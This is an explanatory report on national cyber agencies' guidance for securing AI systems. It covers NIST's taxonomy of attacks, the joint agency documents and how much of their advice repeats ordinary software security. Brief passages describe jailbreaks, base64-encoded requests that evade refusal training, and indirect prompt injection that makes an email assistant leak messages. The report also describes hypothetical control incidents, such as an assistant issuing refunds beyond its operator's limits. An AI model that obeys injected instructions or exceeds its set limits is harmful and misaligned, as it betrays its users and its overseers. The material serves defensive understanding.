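# Government cybersecurity guidance on AI systems as targets of attack

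## What is an attack surface, and what does AI add to it?

Government cybersecurity guidance on AI systems is advice from national cyber agencies on how to protect those systems from attack. The agencies have published it since 2022, often jointly, and it is voluntary unless a law or order makes it binding. They say that ordinary computer security applies to AI systems because they are software, but that AI systems also have some weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Judging whether both claims can be right requires some vocabulary, most of which is older than current AI systems.

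### An ordinary web application

An online furniture shop, for example, lets customers log in, search the catalogue, place orders and upload photographs of damaged goods. Behind the pages, the site has a database of names and addresses, an administrator's login, and a good deal of code that the shop's developers reused from other people.

The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal body for technical standards, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The shop's attack surface is the login form, the search box, the upload button, the administrator's page and each piece of reused code.

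Security engineers group the possible damage under three security goals. Confidentiality fails when a stranger reads customers' addresses. Integrity fails when an attacker changes the price of a sofa to one pound, and availability fails when a flood of junk traffic keeps real customers off the site.

A vulnerability is a weakness that can lead to one of those failures. NIST's *vulnerability* entry lists more than a dozen definitions, some broader than others. Broadly, a vulnerability is any weakness in a system, its procedures or its internal controls that someone could exploit or something could trigger. Narrowly, it is a mistake in computer software that causes unintended behaviour, the kind that gets a number in the public CVE catalogue. Both definitions would cover a flaw in the shop's search box that passes whatever a customer types straight to the database as part of a command. A visitor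 could type a fragment of a command instead of "oak table" and read the whole customer list.

The remedy is a patch, which NIST defines as a change to installed software that corrects a security or functionality problem or adds a capability. A developer finds the line that builds the database command, rewrites it and releases a new version. Security controls are safeguards around the code, such as access limits, logging and encryption. For example, the shop might give its search function a database account that can read the catalogue and do nothing else. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. Controls like this limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

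This routine assumes that the flaw has a specific location, that rewriting the code there removes it, and that if the malicious fragment has no effect when the developer tries it again, it will have no effect later.

### The same shop with a language model

Now the shop adds a customer-service assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A customer asks whether a scratched table qualifies for a refund. The shop's software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, combines them with the developers' standing instructions and the customer's question, and sends it all to the model, which produces an answer. In a more ambitious version, the model also produces commands to look up an order or issue a refund.

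The old attack surface is still there, and there are five new places to attack:

- Training data. The model's supplier probably collected text from across the web. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, point out that a training set may be little more than a published list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of those domains and change what they serve.
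- Model weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Someone who can alter the file can alter the assistant, and someone who can copy it has the model. The file can also carry ordinary malware. In early 2024 more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They exploited a file format that can run code as it loads.
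- Prompts. Anyone who can open the chat window can type anything into it.
- Retrieved documents. Outsiders wrote some of what the assistant draws on, such as manufacturers' manuals or customers' emails. An attacker who can edit one of these never has to visit the shop's website.
- Connected tools. Once software acts on the model's output, whoever can steer the output can steer the action. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. One of its components could pass code to a Python command that runs whatever it receives.

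Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divide the attack surface of an AI system into learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environment and hardware. Much of this is also present in conventional software systems. For example, an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, did not depend on machine learning. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python code under the same name as a PyTorch component. Installation tools gave priority to the public index, so they fetched the malicious package, which sent usernames and system files to the attacker.

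They also argue that these ordinary attacks are often more practical than the mathematical ones common in academic papers. The claim assumes that the attacker already has access to the system, and gaining access to a well-defended system takes most of the effort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that gives the claim some independent support. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had manipulated. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. The sample leaves out every page that fooled the detector completely, so it can't show how often more sophisticated attackers get through.

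An attacker's aims may also change. Smith and Ingram contrast traditional aims, such as gaining higher privileges and moving through a network, with the newer aims of slowing an AI system down, flooding it with false alarms, or quietly making it less accurate.

### The attack classes in NIST's taxonomy

The current edition of the taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. It provides a shared vocabulary and has no legal force. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or computes. It excludes break-ins like the PyTorch one, which existing classifications already cover. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

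Three of the goals are the traditional trio of availability, integrity and confidentiality, with the last renamed "privacy". Privacy here includes keeping the model itself secret. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. For example, an attacker might try to make the system write a fraudulent email, which the shop's old search box could not do.

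In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model itself. In a well-known case from 2013, researchers added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a school bus, and an image classifier labelled the result an ostrich. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which tiny change to each pixel pushes the model furthest towards error. An attacker without a copy can send trial images and observe the model's answers. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 trial images.

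Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter had learned, so that later malicious messages would pass. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they also report that an attacker with little money could control part of the public datasets used for training. These claims can both be true, because the real cases they list all involved systems that kept learning from live input after release, while models trained on web text can be attacked through that text. Many people also use "data poisoning" to mean tampering with the documents a finished model consults, which Vassilev and colleagues discuss under indirect prompt injection.

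Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions about records in their training data, so an attacker can submit a patient's record and use the confidence score to infer whether that patient was in the training set. If the data came from a study of a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Model extraction uses similar queries to learn about the model itself. Researchers have used queries alone to recover one layer of a commercial language model and the model's previously unknown internal dimensions. This is far from a full copy, but each recovered detail makes other attacks easier.

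The remaining class of attacks works through prompts. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. A jailbreak is a direct attack aimed at misuse, such as asking the model to play a character who ignores all rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will process, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker because an incoming email told it to. Prompt injection is a technique that can serve several goals, including misuse, data theft and disruption of a service.

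Defences exist against all of these attacks, but they have a poor record against determined testing. One team tested 13 published defences against evasion and got past every one. Vassilev and colleagues contrast these defences with modern cryptography, which often rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work.

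### Where ordinary practice comes under strain

The developer who fixed the search box could find the faulty line, change it and check the result. Each of these steps is harder with a language model.

An AI assistant's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so it can have gaps where no programmer made a decision. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using ordinary language. But earlier training on web text also taught the model to understand base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in base64 without having learned to refuse it.

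The same input can also give different outputs. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes deterministic AI, which follows strict rules and is predictable, from generative models, which involve probability or randomness. Because of this randomness, a single clean test, which was enough for the search box, is only weak evidence that a generative model will resist an attack. If a malicious instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it 20 times will see nothing wrong about 82% of the time, while an attacker who tries it 500 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

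A flaw in an AI system often can't be traced to a line of code. Vassilev and colleagues observe that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a sofa manual, every line of the program may have run as its author intended. NIST's broad definition of a vulnerability covers this case, but the narrow one, a mistake in software, fits it badly. It is also unclear what a patch would change. The shop can filter the assistant's inputs or remove its access to refunds. The supplier can retrain the model, but researchers have found that some deliberately planted behaviours survive further training.

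These differences between AI and ordinary software have exceptions. Ordinary programs can have timing bugs that appear on only some runs, and a simple classifier with fixed weights will usually return the same label every time. Researchers can sometimes trace a poisoned model back to the training examples responsible. The LangChain flaw had a precise location and received a CVE number like any other software flaw. The field also predates today's chatbots, since researchers were evading machine-learned spam filters by 2004. The differences are greatest in the model itself and much smaller in the code around it.

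### Target, tool, or neither

People use the term "AI security" for three problems without distinguishing them. The one described so far is AI as a target, as when someone attacks the shop's assistant.

Attackers can also use AI as a tool, even against victims who use no AI themselves. One part of GAO's report examines this, and the rest covers defenders' own use of AI and policy options. In one of its cases, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen credentials. The compromised devices had weak passwords and no second login step. Better passwords would have helped in that case, but protecting a language model would not have. GAO also briefly notes that generative AI can expand the attack surface of defenders who adopt it.

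The last problem doesn't involve an attacker. For example, the shop might tell its assistant to clear a backlog of complaints, and the assistant might issue refunds far above the limit its operators set. Since October 2026, US agencies have used the term "control incident" for significant cases of this sort, in which an AI system takes actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

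These categories overlap in practice. An attacker who hijacks the assistant through a poisoned document turns a target into a tool, and a cap on refunds enforced outside the model limits the loss whether or not anyone attacked. But the problems call for different evidence and often for different remedies. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy. Ordinary security terminology is broader, because several of NIST's older definitions of a vulnerability include a weakness that an event triggers by accident.

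## Which agencies have issued guidance, and how do they differ?

Most of this guidance comes from national cyber security centres, which advise governments, companies and the public on protecting computer systems. Several belong to intelligence services, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC published the earliest of these documents, *Principles for the security of machine learning*, in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out.

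The principles are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine learning component. The NCSC wrote them by looking for ways to attack a generic machine learning workflow, from the first design decisions to the disposal of the model. They are not a checklist or a way to grade a system. They leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because that kind of development works differently. A later version, NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, also leaves it out. The omission matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train language models and agents.

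The first joint document was *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released on 27 November 2023. The full list in the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* has 18 countries. A note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), implies 19, but the UK's count of 17 other countries already included the US. CISA counts 23 organisations because some countries signed through more than one. The signatories include all the G7 members, Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but not China or India.

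Those guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, including companies that build on someone else's model. Documents for other readers followed within five months. In January 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for organisations that use AI. CISA lists 11 participating countries, including Australia. In April the US National Security Agency (NSA) led *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems developed elsewhere. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* lists foreign partners from only four countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK), which together with the US form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

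Later guidance covered narrower subjects. In 2025 the NSA and partners addressed the data used to train and run AI systems, and CISA and partners addressed AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) presents both as forerunners of *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) and five other Five Eyes agencies released on 1 May 2026. Three more documents came out that autumn. They covered the copying of US models, how to handle AI agents that break their limits during training and testing, and the cost and supply of AI tokens, the small units of text by which many AI services charge.

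| Date | Document | Lead | Other signers | Main audience | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | *Principles for the security of machine learning* | UK NCSC | None | Anyone developing, deploying or operating machine learning | Voluntary |
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK NCSC, with CISA | Agencies from 16 other countries, plus the NSA and FBI | Providers of AI systems | Voluntary |
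| Jan 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Signals Directorate | Agencies from 10 other countries | Organisations using AI | Voluntary |
| Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | CISA, FBI, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Organisations running AI developed elsewhere | Voluntary |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | US and international partners | Organisations handling data for AI systems | Voluntary |
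| Dec 2025 | Principles for AI in operational technology | CISA, with allied partners | Allied agencies | Critical infrastructure operators | Voluntary |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Joint release | CISA, NSA, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK | Organisations adopting AI agents | Voluntary |
| Sept 2026 | Advisory on the distillation of US models | NSA, FBI, CISA | None | US AI companies | Voluntary |
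| 16 Oct 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | NIST, NSA, CISA | None | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Voluntary; expressly not legal guidance |
| Oct 2026 | *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | CISA, Australia, New Zealand, UK | Organisations that depend on metered AI services | Voluntary |

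### What a co-signature means

In 2023 the NCSC announced that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines. Each agency puts its name on the document and recommends it to the organisations it advises. A hospital in Norway can therefore treat the guidelines as advice from Norway's cyber security centre as well as from the British and American agencies.

It is hard to tell from the announcements how much each agency contributed, because their wording doesn't distinguish an agency that drafted a chapter from one that read the final version and agreed to it. The NCSC credits itself and CISA with developing the 2023 text, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. CISA says the partners in the Australian guide "collaborated" on it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026) describes the token guidance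 as "co-authored".

A co-signature creates no legal duty either. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the 2023 guidelines as recommendations, and CISA encourages organisations to review the deployment guidance and apply it "as applicable". Signing doesn't oblige a government to follow the advice in its own departments, and it isn't evidence that the agency tested the recommended controls. Voluntary advice can still gain legal weight. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an article by lawyers in National Law Review, predicts that the October incident practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, but it cites no court decision that supports this.

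An agency's absence from a joint guide is weak evidence that it disagrees with the guide. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, signed the 2023 guidelines but not the Australian-led guide of January 2024, and it published its own recommendations on generative AI later that year. Sweden did not sign the 2023 guidelines but did sign the Australian-led guide.

### Why the groups got smaller

The number of participating countries fell from 18 to 11 to five in under five months, and in autumn 2026 US agencies issued two documents on their own. The token guidance, backed by all of the Five Eyes, apparently came out on 22 October, six days after the US-only incident practices, so the decline in international cooperation doesn't seem to have been steady. The NSA had also been publishing AI guidance by itself before the autumn. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*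 (Jamison, 2026) reports that in May the agency issued advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools and data.

None of the announcements gives a reason for the smaller groups, but the subjects may help explain them. The 2023 guidelines were partly a diplomatic project, so one aim was to include many countries. They came out weeks after the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the British technology secretary presented them as the next step in the same effort.

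The US-only documents had more domestic origins. In the September advisory, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, meaning the use of US models' outputs to build competing models. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The victims were US companies, and some allied governments might have hesitated to sign the accusation. The incident practices came out of a White House plan, and members of a NIST-run consortium commented on them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

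Half a dozen agencies that already share intelligence can presumably also agree on a text faster than 23 can. But these are guesses, and they don't explain much about early 2024. Running an AI system bought from someone else is as common a problem in Japan or Germany as in the Five Eyes countries.

The narrower groups of signatories have a practical drawback. The agencies of Chile and Nigeria signed the general guidelines of 2023 but not the 2026 advice on agents. Organisations in those countries can still read that advice, but they can't assume that their own government's experts have endorsed it.

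### Warnings about AI as an attacker's tool

In 2026 the agencies also warned about attackers who use AI. On 22 June the heads of six agencies, representing all of the Five Eyes countries, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a short statement to boards and executives. They expected frontier AI models, the most capable available, to transform both attack and defence within months, but cited no incidents or measurements in support.

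The agency heads advised connecting fewer systems to the outside world, installing patches faster, dealing with systems that no longer receive updates, tightening access, and rehearsing for incidents. They wrote that these actions "are not new".

ARTEX is an open-source program that connects language models to tools for breaking into networks. Its developer released it in July 2026 for what he called authorised testing. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies modified by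 others kept circulating.

CISA followed with an alert on 30 November about "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for tools like ARTEX that use language models to automate stages of an attack. The agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, though according to MeriTalk it didn't specify how many. CISA assessed that the tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the vulnerabilities they target. The tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations.

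CISA again recommended familiar measures: fewer systems exposed to the internet, prompt patching, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege, and segmented networks, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that the NSA had recommended much the same a few months earlier in its own document on AI-enabled attackers. Agencies outside the Five Eyes had also given similar advice. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Switzerland's agency added regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Ireland's agency added decoy systems, because tools that sacrifice stealth for speed are likely to trigger them.

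If the techniques are the same, familiar advice is reasonable, at least for prevention. A login that requires a physical security key blocks a stolen password whether a person or a program enters it. Measures that depend on a person reacting in time are more likely to fail. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. He also argues that automated attackers have the time to examine the forgotten subdomains and old interfaces that skilled human attackers used to ignore, so organisations should switch off whatever they don't need.

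The published accounts of CISA's alert establish that the attacks are happening, but they contain no figures on whether organisations with these measures in place fared better than others. The case for the measures rests on how they work against human attackers using the same techniques.

The June statement is in some tension with the agentic guidance that the same six agencies released seven weeks earlier. In May they advised organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and avoid giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In June they urged organisations to build AI into their security operations and to act now. An AI tool that flags odd logins for a person to check is consistent with both, but one that can disconnect machines or disable accounts as fast as an attacker moves needs high privileges over critical systems. The June statement has no guidance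 on how much access to give AI security tools.

### How national approaches differ

The British principles of 2022 start from the premise that "software security relies on understanding how a component or system works", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. Machine learning is unusual because trained models are hard to understand in this way. The NCSC also warned that defences from academic research were often imperfect or untested outside the laboratory, and that nobody could ever guarantee complete security. It therefore suggested placing ordinary rules and limits around the model, so that the wider system stays safe when the model fails.

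US guidance usually starts from the similarity between AI and other software. CISA summarises one of its articles with the sentence "Like any software system, AI must be Secure by Design." Another article CISA lists presents AI red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as part of existing methods for evaluating software.

US and UK guidance differs mostly in emphasis. The UK's NCSC tells readers to use its principles alongside good practice for conventional software, and both countries wrote the 2023 guidelines. But the US places more of the burden on manufacturers. When CISA announced those guidelines, it stressed that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security, while the NCSC, in its 2022 principles, asks something of everyone from data scientists to senior managers.

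The agencies disagree more substantially about openness. CISA's account of secure by design calls for "radical transparency", whereas a recurring theme of the NCSC's 2022 principles is minimising what an adversary knows. The NCSC explains that developers often adapt a public model to a new task instead of training one from scratch. An attacker who knows which public model they used can download it, work out an attack on that copy, and then try the same attack on the finished system. For example, an online shop that announces which public model its photo checker is based on makes this kind of attack easier.

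A company can follow both policies by being open about security failures but careful about design details. The NCSC itself supports responsible disclosure after an attack and acknowledges that sharing research can help everyone. Someone still has to decide whether to disclose information that falls in between, such as the origin of the training data. A customer may need it to judge whether a product is safe, and an attacker may want it for the reason the NCSC gives.

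CISA's phrase about "any software system" is a poor summary of the US position as a whole, because agencies differ in how much they stress AI's similarity to other software. In its May 2026 advice on the Model Context Protocol, the NSA called existing safeguards such as authentication essential, but warned that some of the risks Jamison lists, such as implicit trust between connected tools, can't be patched at a single point. NIST went further in November. In a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, it warned that incident response designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

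Australia's guide defines the subject more broadly because it is for organisations that use AI products and may never build one. The threats CISA lists from it include data poisoning and model theft, but also hallucinations, which are false statements that generative models produce without any attacker. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks, so a manager who reads only the Australian guide will have a broader idea of "AI security" than an engineer who reads only the taxonomy.

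France, Germany and Singapore all signed the 2023 guidelines and have since issued their own guidance. France's ANSSI published recommendations on generative AI in 2024, and in 2025 it joined Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in publishing zero-trust principles for systems built on language models. Zero trust, an older idea from network security, means that no user, device or program is trusted just for being inside the network. Applied to a language model, it means that other software should check the model's requests before carrying them out, even though the model is part of the organisation's own system. The NCSC gave similar advice in 2022, recommending that rules and limits be placed outside the model. The NSA's 2026 advice on AI-enabled attackers also uses the language of zero trust.

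Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024 and later extended them with an addendum on agents. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites the Singaporean guidelines alongside the 2023 guidelines and the NSA-led deployment guidance. British officials evidently consider them compatible enough to recommend together, though citing them together doesn't imply agreement on every point.

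### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, the US documents have also used different terms from everyone else's. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order requiring executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

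The full text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines SI as whatever existing US law means by artificial intelligence. For now, the new term therefore covers the same systems as the old one, probably including ordinary machine-learned spam filters. The definition may change, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

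The term "SI agent", which NIST, the NSA and CISA use, is easy to misunderstand. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms people at every conceivable task. The agencies are not claiming that an "SI agent" can do this.

Some offices changed their names too. NIST's AI centre, which an earlier NIST workshop announcement called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which led the 2024 deployment guidance, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). Anyone searching for US guidance needs both sets of names, because the order doesn't require agencies to change existing regulations,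 contracts or historical documents. News reports can also use the new term for older documents. The Vanguard USA, for example, refers to the "2025 SI Action Plan", which the White House published as an AI plan.

The allies still use the term "AI". Canada published the token guidance in October 2026, after the order, with "AI" in the title, although CISA was a co-author.

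## How much of the guidance is ordinary software security?

The agencies' main shared position is that an AI system is an IT system, and that organisations should secure it within the frameworks they already use for the rest of their IT.

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, an August 2023 post on CISA's blog, Lai and Spring criticized the "mysticism" in discussions of AI and wrote that "AI is a type of software system". They listed ten activities, from design and testing to incident management and end of life, and argued that AI engineers should begin each one with the practices other software engineers already follow. They worried about technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, because AI developers had skipped many ordinary practices and commercial pressure would tempt them to skip more. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security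 by Design for AI* (2023) highlighted a related warning that machine learning code is particularly hard and expensive to fix after release.

Other agencies took the same position. In October 2023, a group of national agencies extended its secure-by-design advice for software manufacturers to the makers of AI systems and models (CISA, 2023). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* presents its list as an addition to the centre's existing IT security actions, not a replacement for them.

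*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by ASD's ACSC (the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies, contains the fullest statement that AI security is part of cyber security. The agencies advised organisations against treating it as "a separate or standalone discipline". They reasoned that AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and depend on other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as any IT system.

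Lai and Spring were writing about products, mostly for the companies that make them. By 2026 the agencies had extended the doctrine to how every organisation should divide up its security work. Neither group denied that AI brings new problems. Lai and Spring conceded that some practices would need additions, and that inputs designed to fool a classifier are "practically different" from the malformed inputs that programmers usually guard against.

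### Sorting the 2023 guidelines

Two documents are general enough to show how much the agencies borrow from ordinary software security. The UK NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* contain 17 recommendations under separate headings, and the NSA-led deployment guidance of 2024 contains 15.

This section sorts the recommendations into three groups. A recommendation is *carried over* if it would still be complete and familiar advice with the word "software" in place of "AI" or "model". It is *adapted* if its aim is familiar but following it takes at least one step that a program without a learned model wouldn't need, such as checking training data for tampering. It is *new* if it makes no sense without a learned model. The agencies have published no such breakdown, so the rule and the counts are this report's own.

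The design stage has the most AI-specific advice, though three of its four recommendations adapt familiar practices. The agencies ask organisations to teach staff about threats to AI, to include those threats in threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system, how, and with what effect), and to design the whole system accordingly. The system design advice includes ordinary measures such as least privilege and secure default settings. The agencies also ask developers to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code and run it in isolation, and to check user feedback before training on it, since "training data defines system behaviour".

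The other design recommendation, on choosing a model, is the only new one in either document. A company choosing a database also compares security features, but it doesn't have to consider training. The number of parameters (weights) affects how much training data a model needs and how well it handles altered inputs. A simpler model may be easier to interpret, which helps engineers find out why it went wrong. Developers can also consider adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks to train a model to resist them.

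At the development stage, the advice on suppliers is clearly ordinary software security, since the agencies want AI suppliers to meet "the same standards your own organisation applies to other software". The advice on technical debt begins "As with any software system", although the agencies expect the debt to be higher for AI because development is fast and there are few established protocols.

The other two development recommendations adapt ordinary security practice to AI. Keeping an inventory of valuable assets is standard, but here the inventory includes prompts, user feedback and any assessments of the model's dangerous capabilities. Organisations should also protect the model's output according to the sensitivity of its inputs, so a summary of a confidential contract needs protection too. The documentation recommendation adds training data sources and the model's known limits to the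 usual technical records, and mentions software bills of materials as one possible format.

Four of the five deployment recommendations come from ordinary software security: securing the infrastructure, preparing for incidents, testing before release, and making the safe way to use the product the easy way. They include keeping offline backups and giving customers audit logs at no extra charge.

The fifth, on protecting the model itself, adapts ordinary security. Ordinary access limits help against theft of the model file but do less against model extraction and other attacks that work through queries, so the agencies add controls on the query interface to detect them. For very sensitive data, they suggest techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. They warn that such mathematical guarantees can be difficult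 or expensive to apply.

Three of the four recommendations for operation are adapted from ordinary software security. A shop that monitors an ordinary website looks for break-ins and faults, but if the site has a learned model, the shop should also look for gradual changes in the model's outputs. These include changes from data drift, where real inputs slowly stop resembling the training data and no attacker is involved. The shop should also log prompts and look for inputs designed to mislead the model. Updates should still be automatic, but a change to the data, the model or the prompt can change behaviour across the whole system, so the agencies advise suppliers to treat a major update like a new version and to support customers, for example with preview access. The fourth recommendation, to share lessons with other organisations, is carried over from ordinary software security.

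### Sorting the deployment guidance

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the deployment and operation stages of the 2023 guidelines. According to an NSA press release (2024), it is intended for defence companies and owners of national security systems. This helps explain some of its demanding measures, such as requiring two people to act together to access the model's weights.

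The agencies write that "models are software, and, like all other software, may have vulnerabilities". They apply this view to responsibility too, recommending that whoever is accountable for an organisation's cyber security should also be accountable for the security of its AI.

Nine of the 15 recommendations in the deployment guidance are carried over from ordinary software security. They cover governance, hardened configurations, network protection, exposed interfaces, access controls, staff training, outside audits, backups and secure deletion. The training advice covers passwords, phishing and the safe handling of data, which makes it even more conventional than the 2023 guidelines' advice to train staff on the particular risks of AI.

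The other six adapt ordinary software security to AI. For example, organisations should inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before using it, and test it with simulated attacks after modifying it. They should watch for very frequent or repetitive inputs, which may come from someone mapping the model's responses automatically.

The heading "Update and patch regularly" shows the difficulty of applying an old practice to AI systems. The only advice under it is to re-test accuracy, performance and security before switching to a new version of the model. That is sensible, but it concerns replacing a model, not repairing a known flaw in one. Conventional patches appear under another heading, for the hardware that runs the model.

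| Stage | Carried over | Adapted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 guidelines** | | | |
| Design | None | Staff awareness; threat modelling; system design | Choice of model |
| Development | Supply chain; technical debt | Assets; documentation | None |
| Deployment | Infrastructure; incident procedures; release testing; ease of safe use | Model protection | None |
| Operation | Sharing lessons | Behaviour monitoring; input monitoring; updates | None |
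| Total (17) | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| **2024 deployment guidance** | | | |
| Environment | Governance; configurations; networks | Architecture | None |
| Protecting the system | Exposed interfaces | Validation; behaviour monitoring; weights | None |
| Operation | Access; training; audits; backups; deletion | Logging; updates | None |
| Total (15) | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Some of these decisions were close. The 2023 advice on incident procedures includes a clause about training responders for AI-related incidents, and the release advice mentions benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model. Moving both to "adapted" would change the 2023 count to five carried over, 11 adapted and one new. Adding the totals for the two documents would count some advice twice, because the 2024 guidance builds on half of the 2023 guidelines and repeats parts of them.

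The agencies' cross-references give a rough measure of how much the deployment guidance overlaps with ordinary security. Ten of its 15 headings cite at least one of the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation. When the guidance came out, Andrew Bolster, a research manager at Synopsys's software security business, similarly described it in Professional Security's *Deploying AI systems best practices* as part of a trend of "doubling down on existing secure software development processes".

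But counting headings understates what is new. Differential privacy, adversarial training and the detection of misleading inputs are specialist techniques, and most of them appear under recommendations with old aims. A security team could complete every item carried over from ordinary security with its existing staff and still have nobody who knows how to do the rest. The counts also don't show which measures work.

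### How NIST extends its catalogues

The joint guides adapt ordinary security practice a sentence or two at a time. NIST does this more systematically because it already maintains long catalogues of security practice. It has chosen to add AI layers to three of them rather than write a separate catalogue for AI.

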